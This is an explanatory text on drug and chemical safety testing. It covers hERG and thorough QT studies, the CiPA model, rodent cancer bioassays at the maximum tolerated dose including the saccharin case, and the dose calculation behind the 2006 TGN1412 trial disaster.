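ICH gives a hypothetical example of the same tradeoff for animal studies. A study that reaches only the high clinical exposure might need to be sensitive enough to detect a change of 5 ms, but if it reaches three times that exposure, being able to detect a change of 10 ms might be enough.

### What happens after an alarm

An alarm in a thorough QT study usually means that the company has to record more ECGs in later trials, including from patients with other risk factors for torsade. It does not mean that the drug causes torsade, and regulators can still approve the drug.

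How much monitoring follows depends on the size of the effect and the dose that caused it. If the test is negative at the normal dose but a higher dose lengthens QT by 10 to 20 ms, routine ECGs are enough, provided patients are unlikely to reach the higher concentration. If the test is positive at the normal dose but QT lengthens by less than 20 ms on average, ICH calls for intensive monitoring in the large trials before approval. Above 20 ms, it suggests intensive monitoring of all patients in the middle and late stages of testing, and possibly 24-hour recordings.

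### The hERG test and its 30-fold margin

Companies want to know about a QT problem before they give a drug to people. S7B, ICH's companion guideline to E14, recommends an animal study and a laboratory test on the hERG channel. Potassium flows out of heart cells through this channel and helps reset them after a beat, so a drug that blocks the channel slows the reset.

Technicians use cultured cells that carry many hERG channels. They control the voltage across a cell's membrane and measure how far the current falls as they add more of the drug. The concentration that halves the current is called the IC₅₀. They then calculate

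margin = IC₅₀ ÷ highest free concentration in patients' blood,

where "free" means not attached to blood proteins. If the IC₅₀ is 3,000 nanomolar and the free concentration reaches 100, the margin is 30. Unlike most safety margins, this one starts from a concentration at which the drug has a large effect. By simple binding theory, a drug with a margin of 30 still blocks about 3% of the channels at the concentration that patients reach.

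The number 30 comes from Redfern, Carlsson and colleagues' *Relationships between preclinical cardiac electrophysiology, clinical QT interval prolongation* (2003). They collected published data on 100 drugs, 52 of which had both hERG results and free blood concentrations, and grouped the drugs by their record in patients.

| Record in patients | hERG margins |
|---|---|
| Drugs for abnormal heart rhythms, except amiodarone | 0.1 to 31 |
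| Withdrawn because of torsade | 0.31 to 13 |
| Measurable rate or many reports of torsade | 0.03 to 35 |
| Isolated reports of torsade | 0.13 to 35,700 |
| No reports of torsade | Mostly above 30, but 1.7 for verapamil |

Redfern and colleagues concluded that a 30-fold margin "may suffice" for drugs already in clinical trials. They advised companies to consider a larger margin for future drugs, especially those for less serious diseases. The 30-fold limit was slightly too low even for their own data, in which known dangerous drugs had margins of up to 35. The margin of 35,700 was for nifedipine, and the isolated reports of torsade with that drug had nothing to do with channel block.

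These data came from laboratories that used different temperatures and electrical protocols. Ridder and colleagues later analysed results for 28 drugs from several laboratories that used the same protocol and tested the drugs blind. Clinical experts had already classed 19 of the drugs as high or intermediate risk for torsade and nine as low risk. With a 30-fold limit, the test wrongly cleared 27% of the riskier drugs and wrongly flagged 33% of the low-risk ones. With a 300-fold limit, it wrongly cleared 2% of the riskier drugs but wrongly flagged 67% of the low-risk ones.

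A margin above 30 therefore divides the odds that a drug is risky by only about 2.5, while a margin above 300 divides them by 16.5. An alarm becomes less informative as the limit rises, multiplying the odds by 2.2 at a limit of 30 and by 1.5 at a limit of 300.

Even a 300-fold limit would miss some drugs that lengthen QT. *The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans* identifies 15 drugs that lengthened QT in thorough QT studies despite hERG margins above 30, including seven with margins above 300. Some of the hERG measurements may have been faulty, and a drug can lengthen QT without causing torsade, but a large margin doesn't guarantee that a drug won't lengthen QT in people.

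The margin also depends on how the laboratory stimulates the cells. In a computer simulation by Ridder and colleagues, terfenadine's IC₅₀ was 394 nanomolar when the voltage pulses were slow and 54 nanomolar when the voltage imitated a heartbeat. At the same dose, the drug's margin would have been seven times larger with the slow pulses. A 30-fold limit derived with one protocol therefore can't be applied to another.

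### Verapamil and the false alarms

Verapamil is a medicine for high blood pressure and some heart conditions. Redfern and colleagues found that it did not lengthen QT in people and had no reports of torsade. But its margin is 1.7, so it should block more than a third of the hERG channels at the concentrations patients reach. By this measure, it looks as dangerous as drugs that left the market.

The likely reason is that verapamil also blocks calcium channels. Calcium flowing into the heart cell during a beat delays the reset, while potassium flowing out causes it, so blocking both flows largely cancels the effect on QT. The hERG test measures only the potassium flow, so it flags a danger that the calcium block largely removes.

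Verapamil would probably pass a thorough QT study, but QT studies can give false alarms too, because some drugs that lengthen the QT interval carry little risk of torsade. *Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction* (Li, Ridder and colleagues, 2018) describes the S7B and E14 tests as sensitive but not specific. As a result, companies dropped or neglected many drugs that may have posed no real risk of torsade.

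### The CiPA programme

Researchers set up the Comprehensive *In Vitro* Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA) to reduce these false alarms. They measure how a drug affects several of the heart cell's currents, including hERG, the calcium current and two sodium currents, and feed the results into a computer model of a human heart cell. The model adds up the charge that flows during a simulated beat at one to four times the highest free concentration of the drug in patients. The average across these concentrations is the drug's torsade score, and a lower score means a higher risk.

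Li and colleagues used 12 drugs to build the model and set the boundaries between high, intermediate and low risk. They fixed the model, the boundaries and the measures of success before testing the model on 16 other drugs. This guarded against the selective use of data that had spoiled the Duke cancer research.

They ran the test with two sets of laboratory data. The first was measured by hand, and the second combined the same hand-measured hERG data with automated measurements of the other currents. The model had an 89% chance of ranking a high- or intermediate-risk drug as more dangerous than a low-risk one with the first set, and a 98% chance with the second.

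Sorting drugs into categories was harder. With the hand-measured data, the model wrongly put one of the 11 riskier drugs, risperidone, in the low-risk group and raised a false alarm for one of the five low-risk drugs, metoprolol. With the partly automated data, it missed risperidone and clozapine but raised no false alarms. A low-risk result therefore reduced the odds that a drug was risky by a factor of 8.8 with the hand-measured data and 5.5 with the partly automated data. Both reductions are larger than a hERG margin of 30 achieves, and they come without the many false alarms that a margin of 300 produces.

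However, these samples are small. A test that wrongly flags 45% of low-risk drugs would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of five. Catching ten of 11 riskier drugs is also compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 64%.

Some of the errors came from the laboratory data. Domperidone, a nausea drug of intermediate risk, strongly blocked the calcium current in the hand-measured data but not in the automated data. The model classified it correctly using the hand-measured data, but as high risk using the automated data. A model that accounts for calcium block can avoid a false alarm about a drug like verapamil only if the laboratory has measured that block properly.

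### Combining laboratory and clinical evidence

Strauss, Wu and colleagues recount that some industry scientists proposed a simpler way to reduce the number of thorough QT studies. These scientists argued that a drug might need no detailed QT study in people if it was "double-negative", meaning that neither the hERG test nor the animal study found a problem. ICH's more cautious 2022 questions and answers let companies use double-negative results to strengthen ECG data from people that would not be enough alone. For example, a company that cannot safely test twice the high clinical exposure can still omit the positive control if it has reached the high clinical exposure and the drug is double-negative. Models like CiPA's are an optional follow-up when the basic laboratory tests suggest a risk.

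ICH also made the hERG test more rigorous. A laboratory now has to compare a drug's margin with those of drugs known to cause torsade, measured with the same protocol, rather than with a universal 30-fold limit. It also has to test one of these reference drugs as a positive control. If the control's result is outside the expected range, the study is "inconclusive", and ICH advises against using it to support the clinical data.

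The change matters most for drugs that are too toxic to give to healthy volunteers, such as many cancer treatments. Researchers must test these in patients, often without a placebo, a positive control or a dose above the normal one. About a quarter of the QT studies that companies submit to the FDA, the US drug regulator, fall under the rule for such cases. Previously, even a good result often supported only the conclusion that the drug had "no large QT effects". Regulators can now conclude that the risk is low if the drug is double-negative, the upper bound in patients is below 10 ms, and the trials show no excess of events that could signal torsade. Without the laboratory evidence or a positive control, an upper bound below 10 ms supports only the claim that the true average effect is unlikely to be as large as 20 ms.

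## Cancer tests in rodents at the highest tolerated dose

A chemical can take decades to cause cancer in people, so toxicologists test chemicals on rats and mice, which live only two or three years. In the standard test, the two-year bioassay, they give the animals the chemical for most of their lives and then count the tumours.

*Toxicity Testing in the 21st Century* describes the protocol of the National Toxicology Program, the US government body that standardised the test. Technicians start dosing male and female rats and mice at five to six weeks old. They use three dose groups and an untreated control group, each usually with about 50 animals of each sex. The top dose is the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the highest that does not significantly increase deaths or cause more than 10% weight loss compared with the controls. Researchers estimate it from shorter studies and usually set the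 other doses at a half or a quarter of it.

### Why the dose has to be high

By the rule of three, finding no tumours in 50 animals excludes only risks above about 6%. Regulators may care about a lifetime risk as low as one in a million, which would mean about 340 cancers among the 340 million people in the United States. To exclude that risk at the dose people receive, researchers would need three million animals. Instead, they raise the dose until even a weak carcinogen (a substance that causes cancer) should produce enough tumours to detect in 50 animals.

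Untreated rodents get tumours too, which makes an effect harder to detect. In a test with 50 treated animals and 50 controls, if no controls have a certain tumour, five treated animals must have it for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If five controls have it, about 13 treated animals must have it. *Scientific Considerations for Evaluating Cancer Bioassays Conducted by the Ramazzini Institute* calls this limited statistical power a major shortcoming of rodent cancer tests.

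### From the test dose to the human dose

Regulators then have to estimate the risk at the much lower doses people receive. The simplest way is to assume that risk is proportional to dose. If a chemical causes tumours in 10% of the animals at the test dose, a hundred-thousandth of that dose gives a risk of 0.10 ÷ 100,000, or one in a million.

This calculation needs the premise that no dose is too small to cause cancer. *Hazardous Waste Site Management* explains the reasoning: a single interaction can be enough to cause a mutation or start a cancer, so any exposure carries some risk. Most other poisons do no harm below a certain dose, called the threshold. The "one-hit" model expresses the premise as

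P(d) = 1 − e^(−qd),

where P is the added risk at dose d and q measures the chemical's potency. At low doses this is very nearly qd, a straight line. The table compares it with two other assumptions that give the same 10% risk at the test dose.

| Assumption | Risk at 1/100 of the test dose | Risk at 1/100,000 of the test dose | Dose with a risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk proportional to dose | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1/100,000 of the test dose |
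| Risk proportional to dose squared | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 1/316 of the test dose |
| Threshold at 1/10 of the test dose | None | None | Just above 1/10 of the test dose |

The bioassay can't show which assumption is right. At half the test dose, the first predicts 2.5 tumours among 50 animals and the second predicts 1.25. Chance would easily hide that difference, but a regulator who uses the first assumption would set a limit about 300 times lower than one who uses the second. Nichols and Zeckhauser report in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that the one-hit model often puts the risk at hundreds or thousands of times what other models give.

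The straight line also limits what a tumour-free result proves. If none of 50 animals develops a tumour at the MTD, the 6% upper bound on risk falls in proportion to the dose and reaches one in a million at about 1/60,000 of the MTD. For workers who receive a hundredth of the MTD, the bound is still six in 10,000. This bound assumes that people are no more sensitive than the animals. Goodman and Wilson treat extrapolation from rodents to people and from high doses to low ones as separate steps, and a test can mislead at either.

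Assuming that risk is proportional to dose usually errs on the side of caution, but it can underestimate the risk at low doses if the harm levels off at high ones. This can happen with chemicals that become dangerous only after the body's enzymes convert them, because the enzymes can reach their limit. *Conflicting Views on Chemical Carcinogenesis* gives the example of 1,3-butadiene, a gas that researchers tested on rats at 1,000 and 8,000 parts per million, although the rats' metabolism keeps pace with the concentration only up to about 1,000. If rats at the higher concentration converted only twice as much of the gas as rats at the lower one, a straight line drawn down from the higher concentration would underestimate the risk at low doses by a factor of four.

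### The objection of Ames and Gold

Berkeley scientists Bruce Ames and Lois Gold argued that the high dose itself causes many of the tumours. In *Chemical carcinogenesis* (1990), they counted 427 chemicals that researchers had tested in both rats and mice. Of the 350 synthetic industrial chemicals, 212 had caused cancer in at least one adequate experiment, as had 37 of the 77 natural ones. Scientists in the 1970s had expected only a small proportion of chemicals to be carcinogens.

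If half of all chemicals test positive, a positive result can at most double the probability that a chemical is dangerous. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chemicals cause cancer in people at the doses they receive, and 500 test positive. Even if the positives include all 50, the other 450 are false positives, so the probability rises only from 5% to 10%. The real proportion of chemicals that would test positive is uncertain because nobody has tested a random sample. Ames and Gold acknowledge that researchers chose some chemicals because they looked suspicious, but say most were chosen because industry used them widely.

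Their explanation begins with DNA damage from normal metabolism, which they estimate at about 100,000 hits per cell per day in rats. Cells repair most of it, but if a cell divides before the repair, the damage can become a permanent mutation. A nearly toxic dose kills cells, and the survivors divide to replace them. A chemical that does not damage DNA directly could therefore cause tumours at the MTD but not at a dose too low to kill cells. In support, Ames and Gold point out that about 40% of the chemicals that cause cancer at the MTD do not cause mutations in a standard laboratory test on *Salmonella* bacteria.

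Ames and Gold also apply the argument to chemicals that damage DNA. When researchers gave rats diethylnitrosamine, the DNA damage rose in proportion to the dose, but the extra cell division began only above a threshold. Near the MTD, the number of tumours rose more steeply than the dose, so a tenfold cut in such a dose would reduce the risk by much more than tenfold. If Ames and Gold are right, testing at the MTD has the same fault as testing packaging at a temperature high enough to change the plastic, because it creates a condition that does not arise in use.

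### The case for testing at the MTD

*Conflicting Views on Chemical Carcinogenesis* defends the bioassay by arguing that groups of about 50 animals per sex and dose are so small that researchers need high doses to find hazards at all. It adds that they use the lower doses to learn how the risk changes with dose. J. K. Haseman had published evidence for the need for high doses in 1985. According to Ames and Gold, his analysis of 52 tests found that more than two-thirds of the carcinogenic effects would have been missed if the top dose had been half the MTD.

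Haseman's result shows how much sensitivity the tests would lose at a lower dose, but it fits both sides' explanations of the tumours. Ames and Gold would expect many effects to disappear when the dose no longer kills cells. If risk were proportional to dose, many effects would also stop being statistically significant, because a lower dose would cause fewer tumours. For a tumour that never occurs in controls, a true rate of 20% would give a significant result in 98% of experiments, but a rate of 10% would do so in only 57%.

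Hoel, Haseman and three colleagues tested the cell-killing explanation more directly in 1988. If it were right, organs that developed tumours should also tend to show toxic damage. They looked at 53 carcinogens and found no major effect of toxicity on the development of cancer. Ames and Gold reply that nobody had measured cell division in those organs, and that cells can divide rapidly without visible damage. The objection is fair, but their own explanation needs the same kind of measurements, and they concede that few experiments had yet studied the role of cell division in rodent cancers.

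They also accept that some strong mutagens, such as 2-acetylaminofluorene, cause liver tumours in mice at moderate doses that do not increase cell division. The tumour count at the MTD therefore doesn't distinguish chemicals that are dangerous at lower doses from those that are dangerous only at doses that poison the animal.

### Saccharin

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, became the best-known disputed cancer finding from such tests. In four studies of up to 30 months, male rats developed more bladder tumours when sodium saccharin made up more than 1% of their diet. The FDA proposed a ban in 1977. According to the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, Congress instead allowed saccharin in foods that carried a warning. The National Toxicology Program listed saccharin in 1981 as "reasonably anticipated to be a human carcinogen".

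Researchers then worked out how the tumours arose. According to the National Toxicology Program's *Substances Delisted from the Report on Carcinogens*, several conditions in the rats' urine had to occur together or in sequence. The rats produced more urine, which was less concentrated overall but contained more sodium and had a pH above 6.5. Crystals or other solids formed in it and damaged the lining of the bladder, whose cells multiplied in response. Male rats naturally have a lot of protein in their urine, which may partly explain why they were the most affected.

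The bladder damage followed diets with at least 3% sodium saccharin, while results at lower concentrations were inconsistent. For a person who eats 500 grams of dry food a day, 3% would be 15 grams. Saccharin is roughly 300 times as sweet as sugar, so 15 grams would be about as sweet as 4.5 kilograms of sugar.

Studies of people found no clear link between sweeteners and bladder cancer. Rates did not clearly rise as sweetener use grew from the 1940s, once researchers allowed for smoking. People with diabetes, who presumably consume more sweeteners, had no more bladder cancer than others. But most of these studies asked about artificial sweeteners in general, and the National Toxicology Program could not rule out a small added risk for groups such as heavy users.

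The International Agency for Research on Cancer decided in 1999 that the mechanism in rats did not apply to people, because human urine differs too much from rat urine. OEHHA, California's environmental health hazard agency, reports that the National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list the next year. The warning label was then removed, according to AFP's *US removes saccharin from hazards list* (2010).

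Some scientists disagreed. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* notes that the programme's own scientific advisers had voted 4–3 against the removal in 1997. The group cites tumours in other organs and argues that saccharin might also cause cancer in some other way. The National Toxicology Program did find tumours in some mouse studies, but it considered the mouse results inconsistent and some of the studies flawed. The mechanism in rats explains the bladder tumours but can't rule out every other way saccharin might cause cancer, so the case for removal also depended on the human data, which had gaps.

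Kenneth Olden, who directed the institute that published the list, defended both listing saccharin and later removing it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*, he called the original listing "a prudent, protective step". On that view, the tumours justified caution while nobody knew how they arose, and better evidence later justified the removal.

### Judging an alarm by its mode of action

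A chemical's mode of action is the series of steps by which it causes tumours. To judge whether tumours in rodents matter for people, toxicologists ask whether experiments have established these steps in the animal, whether the same steps could occur in people, and whether they would occur at the doses people receive. If the evidence is too weak to rule out a danger to people, the cautious course is to assume that the tumours are relevant to them.

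The main difference for saccharin was between species, but for ethyl acrylate, an ingredient of paints and plastics, it was the dose and how it was given. Researchers pumped the chemical, dissolved in corn oil, into the stomachs of rats and mice for two years, and tumours grew in the forestomach, the first part of a rodent's stomach. High concentrations had irritated the tissue and made its cells multiply. The chemical did not cause tumours in animals that inhaled it, drank it in water or had it painted on their skin. Prolonged human exposure at high concentrations is unlikely, partly because the chemical smells acrid, so the National Toxicology Program removed it from its list too. This case supports Ames and Gold's explanation, at least for one chemical and one organ.

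Toxicologists can test a proposed mode of action. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline S1B(R1) on testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (2022) suggests measuring hormone levels and cell growth at different doses, or stopping the drug to see whether the changes reverse. If researchers think a hormone imbalance causes the tumours, they can partly correct the imbalance in another study to see how this affects the tumours.

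This work takes time, and in the meantime an alarm may lead companies to abandon a useful drug or regulators to restrict a harmless product. Ames and Gold add that repeated scares about doubtful hazards distract people from established causes of cancer, such as tobacco. The European Medicines Agency describes rodent tumours that have no relevance to a drug's actual use as a "dilemma" for regulators, companies and the public.

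### When cautious assumptions multiply

The linear model is one of several cautious choices in a cancer risk estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe others that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made in the 1980s. Its assessors used the most sensitive strain of animal and counted benign tumours together with malignant ones. They converted doses from animals to people by body surface area instead of weight, which raised estimates about 13-fold for mice and six-fold for rats. To estimate the greatest risk to any individual, they assumed someone spent a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot.

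The effects of these choices multiply. If an estimate is the product of five independent factors, and assessors set each at twice its expected value, the result is 32 (2⁵) times the expected risk. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried two options for each of three factors and got estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000. Nobody could say which was best, but standard EPA practice would have chosen the cautious option at each step. Officials then usually saw a single "plausible upper bound", without the range or the most likely value.

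Burmaster and Harris make a related criticism in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, about the US programme for cleaning up contaminated sites. The EPA had decided that no more than 5 to 10% of the people who might be exposed should face a risk above its target. Burmaster and Harris argue that the EPA's detailed instructions to assessors distorted this decision. To see how that can happen, suppose the risk is the product of five independent, equally uncertain factors whose logarithms follow a bell curve. If assessors set each factor at a value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding, the true risk has only about one chance in 8,500 of exceeding their estimate.

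Uneven caution can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one chemical causes cancer in one person in 100,000 and assessors overestimate its risk 100-fold, while another causes it in one in 10,000 and they overestimate its risk only two-fold. The first will appear five times as dangerous as the second, although it is really a tenth as dangerous. Nichols and Zeckhauser therefore argue that cautious estimates may reduce overall safety.

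Risk assessors have disputed the charge of excessive caution. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency responded to similar complaints from Congress. One reason to test the most sensitive animals is that some people are more sensitive than average. Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that officials may choose to be cautious, but want that choice to be visible and separate from the scientific estimate.

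### Replacing some rat studies

Drug regulators have since made the two-year rat study optional for some drugs. Under the 2022 guideline, a company can first assess six kinds of evidence: the biology of the drug's target, its effects on other targets, tissue changes in earlier animal studies, hormonal effects, genetic damage and effects on the immune system. If the evidence shows that the drug is likely or unlikely to cause cancer in people, a rat study would add nothing. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company should do the study.

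Regulators still usually recommend a mouse study. Companies can run a shorter one by using mice with an added human cancer gene. The guideline also lets them choose the top dose in these mice by exposure instead of toxicity, at 50 times the exposure in patients, compared with 25 times for two-year studies in ordinary rodents. In a review of 53 compounds tested in the mice with the added gene, all the drug-related tumours had appeared by the 50-fold level.

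ICH based the change partly on past studies of 182 compounds. When a drug showed no genetic damage, hormonal effects or suspicious tissue changes in earlier studies, the two-year rat study was negative in 82% of cases. Reviewers doubted that the tumours in the other 18% were relevant to people.

The *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (2024) then tested whether experts could make such judgements in advance. Companies submitted their assessments before they had the rat study results, and regulators reviewed them without knowing which company or drug was involved. Companies proposed omitting the rat study for 31 of the 45 drugs. The regulators were more cautious, and unanimously agreed with the company that the study would add nothing for 12 drugs, or 27% of the 45. For seven of the 31 drugs, no regulator agreed, and three of those seven studies turned out positive or equivocal.

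The greatest danger was that experts would wrongly expect no tumours. At least one regulator placed 12 drugs in the category with little or no expected risk to rats or people. Nine of their rat studies were negative and two were equivocal, but one drug caused uterine cancer at exposures not far above those in patients. An earlier six-month study of that drug had found much heavier uteruses in treated rats, but neither the company nor the regulators recognised this as a warning. Regulators now treat heavier reproductive organs as a possible risk factor. One miss in 12 is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 34%.

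For another 12 drugs, at least one regulator expected rat tumours that would be irrelevant to people. Only four of the 12 rat studies were positive, and some tumours appeared in unexpected places. One drug caused leukaemia and an unexpected type of thyroid tumour, but the exposures were 66 and 72 times those in patients. The regulators judged that none of the tumours in the four positive studies indicated a risk to people, because of how the tumours arose or how high the exposure was.

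Companies chose which drugs to submit, and ICH had encouraged them to submit those that seemed not to need a rat study, so the 27% may not apply to drugs in general. The regulators could also check the predictions only against the rat results, so predicting no cancer would have counted as correct for a drug that causes cancer in people but not in rats.

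## The TGN1412 drug trial: a 500-fold safety margin that did not protect

In March 2006, an antibody called TGN1412 nearly killed six men in London, although it had done monkeys no apparent harm. The German company TeGenero had developed it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. TGN1412 attaches to CD28, a receptor on T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. CD28 normally supports a signal from another receptor, but TGN1412 can activate T cells without that signal. In animals, it had mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system.

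*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who treated the men, describes the first trial of TGN1412 in people. Of the eight healthy volunteers, six received 0.1 mg of the drug per kilogram of body weight and two received a placebo. Within 90 minutes, all six were reacting to the drug, with symptoms such as severe headache, back pain and nausea. It had caused a cytokine storm, a flood of the signalling proteins that drive inflammation. The median level of one of these proteins, TNF-α, rose from 2.8 picograms per millilitre of blood to 1,760 after an hour and 4,676 after four.

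Within 16 hours, all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for eight days and the other for 16. One man was left with patches of dead tissue on his fingers and all his toes. Regulators tested the same batch of the drug and found no contamination and no mistake in how it had been made or given.

The dose was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated, according to slides published by PMDA, Japan's drug regulator.

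### How TeGenero arrived at the dose

To set a first human dose, toxicologists usually start from the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose at which they see no harm in animals. They convert it to an equivalent human dose and divide that by a safety factor, in case people are more sensitive than the animals. FDA guidance from 2005 set the default factor at ten or more.

Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a presentation for a drug industry taskforce, reconstructs the calculation for TGN1412:

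1. The NOAEL in monkeys was 50 mg/kg.
2. Toxicologists generally convert doses between species by body surface area. This divides the monkey dose by about three and gives a human equivalent of 16 mg/kg.
3. The default factor of ten reduces this to 1.6 mg/kg.
4. TeGenero used a factor of 160 instead, which gave 0.1 mg/kg.

A factor of about three in the 500-fold difference was therefore only a conversion between species. The remaining 160-fold was the safety factor, still 16 times the default. But Sims notes that the calculation made no adjustment for differences between monkeys and people in how strongly the drug binds or acts.

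The monkey studies covered doses from 0.1 to 50 mg/kg, according to *Severity of the TGN1412 trial disaster* (2015), a presentation published by the scientific institute HESI. The NOAEL was therefore the highest dose tested, and nobody had found a dose that made the monkeys ill.

A NOAEL also depends on which effects the testers regard as harmful. The Register (2006) reported that some monkeys had temporary swelling, which TeGenero attributed to a build-up of the regulatory T cells that the drug was supposed to multiply. The company reasonably took the swelling as a sign that the drug was working, so it did not treat the one visible reaction in the monkeys as a warning.

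### Why the monkeys stayed healthy

Macaques seemed a good choice for the safety tests. According to the review *TGN1412*, the antibody binds weakly to the CD28 of rodents but strongly to that of macaques. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* later sequenced CD28 from 25 macaques and found that the part outside the cell, where the drug attaches, was identical to the human version. Yet in the monkeys' T cells, TGN1412 did not cause the rise in calcium that is an early sign of activation.

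Eastwood, Findlay and colleagues (2010), in *Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression*, traced the cytokines to CD4+ effector memory T cells, which have responded to a germ before and can react quickly when they meet it again. These cells carry CD28 in people but not in the species used to test TGN1412. Pallardy and Hünig (2010) described the problem as "right target, wrong cell" in *Primate testing of TGN1412*.

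If these cells caused the storm, no dose would have revealed the danger in monkeys, because monkeys had no equivalent cells that could respond to the drug. They still looked like a suitable test species because the drug could attach to CD28 on their other T cells and make some of them multiply.

Other differences may have contributed. *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, a review, reports that regulatory T cells quickly counteracted the activation in animals. A much larger dose would probably not have overwhelmed these cells, because 50 mg/kg was enough to occupy nearly every CD28 receptor.

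The other end of the antibody, the Fc region, may have mattered too, because it can attach to receptors on other immune cells. TeGenero had chosen a type of antibody that was supposed to avoid this, but the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2019), a German drug regulator, reports that such contacts contribute to the cytokine storm in laboratory tests. *Living in LALA land?*, a review of ways to weaken the Fc region's effects, suggests that researchers have underestimated the role of these effects in the London trial.

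### What a safety margin measures

Suppose people are *s* times as sensitive to a drug as animals are. If testers divide the animals' no-effect dose by a factor *F*, the result is safe for people as long as *F* is at least *s*. TeGenero's factor of 160 would have been enough if people had been 100 times as sensitive as monkeys.

This reasoning assumes that the harm can occur in both species and that only the dose that causes it differs. If the animals can't have the reaction, *s* has no value, and their no-effect dose doesn't show what dose becomes dangerous in people. A large enough factor would still have led to a harmless dose of TGN1412, but the monkey results couldn't show how large it had to be.

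The monkeys lacked a mechanism of harm that the volunteers had, so the test gave a false clear result. This is the reverse of the saccharin case, where the test gave a false alarm because male rats had a mechanism that people lacked. TeGenero had made the test much stricter in dose, but the ordering assumption in the argument from a clear result was still false.

A positive control would have exposed the problem only if it acted through the same cells as TGN1412. Eastwood and colleagues found that other antibodies known to cause cytokine release in patients do so mainly through natural killer cells, a different kind of white blood cell. Monkeys could have reacted to one of those antibodies and still been unable to react to TGN1412 as people did.

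### The laboratory tests

Standard tests on human cells had also shown no sign of danger, according to HESI, so differences between species can't explain that result. The problem was how the testers presented the drug to the cells.

In the study *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*, researchers reproduced the reaction by exposing human white blood cells to the antibody after fixing it to a surface. The cells released large amounts of cytokines and multiplied rapidly. The researchers concluded that the volunteers had received close to the dose that stimulates the immune system most. The surface may have this effect because it holds the antibodies in place, much as Fc receptors on other cells can in the body.

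The British government had asked an expert group led by Gordon Duff to investigate the trial. Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* describes the laboratory result as crucial to the group's final report. Until then, investigators had no precise explanation to guide reforms and could offer only the obvious advice to dose volunteers separately.

In later tests, Stebbings, Eastwood and colleagues found that the cytokine IL-2 distinguished TGN1412 from the other antibodies they tested (*Use of flow cytometry for investigating immunomodulatory effects of medicines*). According to HESI's presentation, the severity of the reaction correlated with the amount of IL-2. A test that measured only other cytokines might therefore have underestimated the danger.

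A more realistic test does not always catch more. Whole blood resembles the inside of a vein more closely than separated cells on a coated surface do, but Vessillier, Eastwood and colleagues (2015), in *Cytokine release assays for the prediction of therapeutic mAb safety*, found that whole-blood tests predicted the TGN1412 reaction poorly. The coated surface is not best for every drug, and HESI recommends dissolved antibody for detecting some other kinds of cytokine release.

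These researchers knew which reaction to look for. A test that catches TGN1412 has caught one known hazard, and by the rule of three, one success is weak evidence of how often it would catch a new one.

### Starting from the smallest active dose

Sims argues that a first trial should begin with the lowest dose that researchers expect to be active, called the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), rather than the highest dose they expect to be safe. Researchers estimate the MABEL partly from the drug's action on human cells, so they can estimate it even when no animal reacts to the drug as people do.

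One way is to calculate how many receptors the drug will occupy. For a 70 kg man, TeGenero's dose came to 7 mg. In 2.5 litres of plasma, the liquid part of blood, this gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar (nM). The fraction of receptors occupied is approximately

C ÷ (C + K),

where C is the concentration of free antibody and K is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied. For TGN1412, K is 1.88 nM, so the starting dose would have occupied about 90% of the CD28 receptors. That may be acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor. For one that activates CD28, Sims suggests less than 10%, which corresponds to about 0.001 mg/kg.

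The table applies the same calculation to each step of TeGenero's method.

| Basis for the dose | Dose (mg/kg) | CD28 receptors occupied in a person |
|---|---|---|
| NOAEL in monkeys | 50 | Over 99.9% |
| Human equivalent | 16 | 99.9% |
| Default factor of ten | 1.6 | 99% |
| Dose in the London trial | 0.1 | 90% |
| MABEL | 0.001 | Under 10% |

TeGenero's method reduced the dose 500-fold but reduced the drug's expected binding by only about a tenth. At such high doses, most of the antibody has no free receptor to attach to, so removing the excess has little effect on binding.

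Sims gets a similar answer from an experiment published in 2003, in which the mouse antibody from which TeGenero derived TGN1412 made human T cells multiply at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. Reaching that concentration in 2.5 litres of plasma takes 0.25 mg, or 0.003 to 0.004 mg/kg. The two antibodies may differ in potency, but both calculations give a dose far below the one in the trial.

On this basis, Sims recommends a starting dose of 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the volunteers received. The calculation does not prove that this dose would have been harmless, and researchers eventually have to raise the dose into the active range. If they had started there and tripled the dose for each new group, the fifth group would have received 0.081 mg/kg, close to the London dose. But by then they could have seen milder reactions in the earlier groups and stopped.

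### One volunteer at a time

The staff in London started the infusions ten minutes apart. The earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, and by then the staff would have reached the sixth of the eight volunteers. If they had given the drug to one man and waited two hours, they could have spared the other five men who received it.

Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reports that Duff's group proposed this precaution in its interim report, recommending that only one person get the first dose, with enough time for any reaction to develop. The group also noted that researchers had no access to information about earlier trials that others had halted for safety reasons. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* reports that the final report kept many of the interim recommendations, including a broader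 approach to calculating doses and outside expert advice on riskier drugs.

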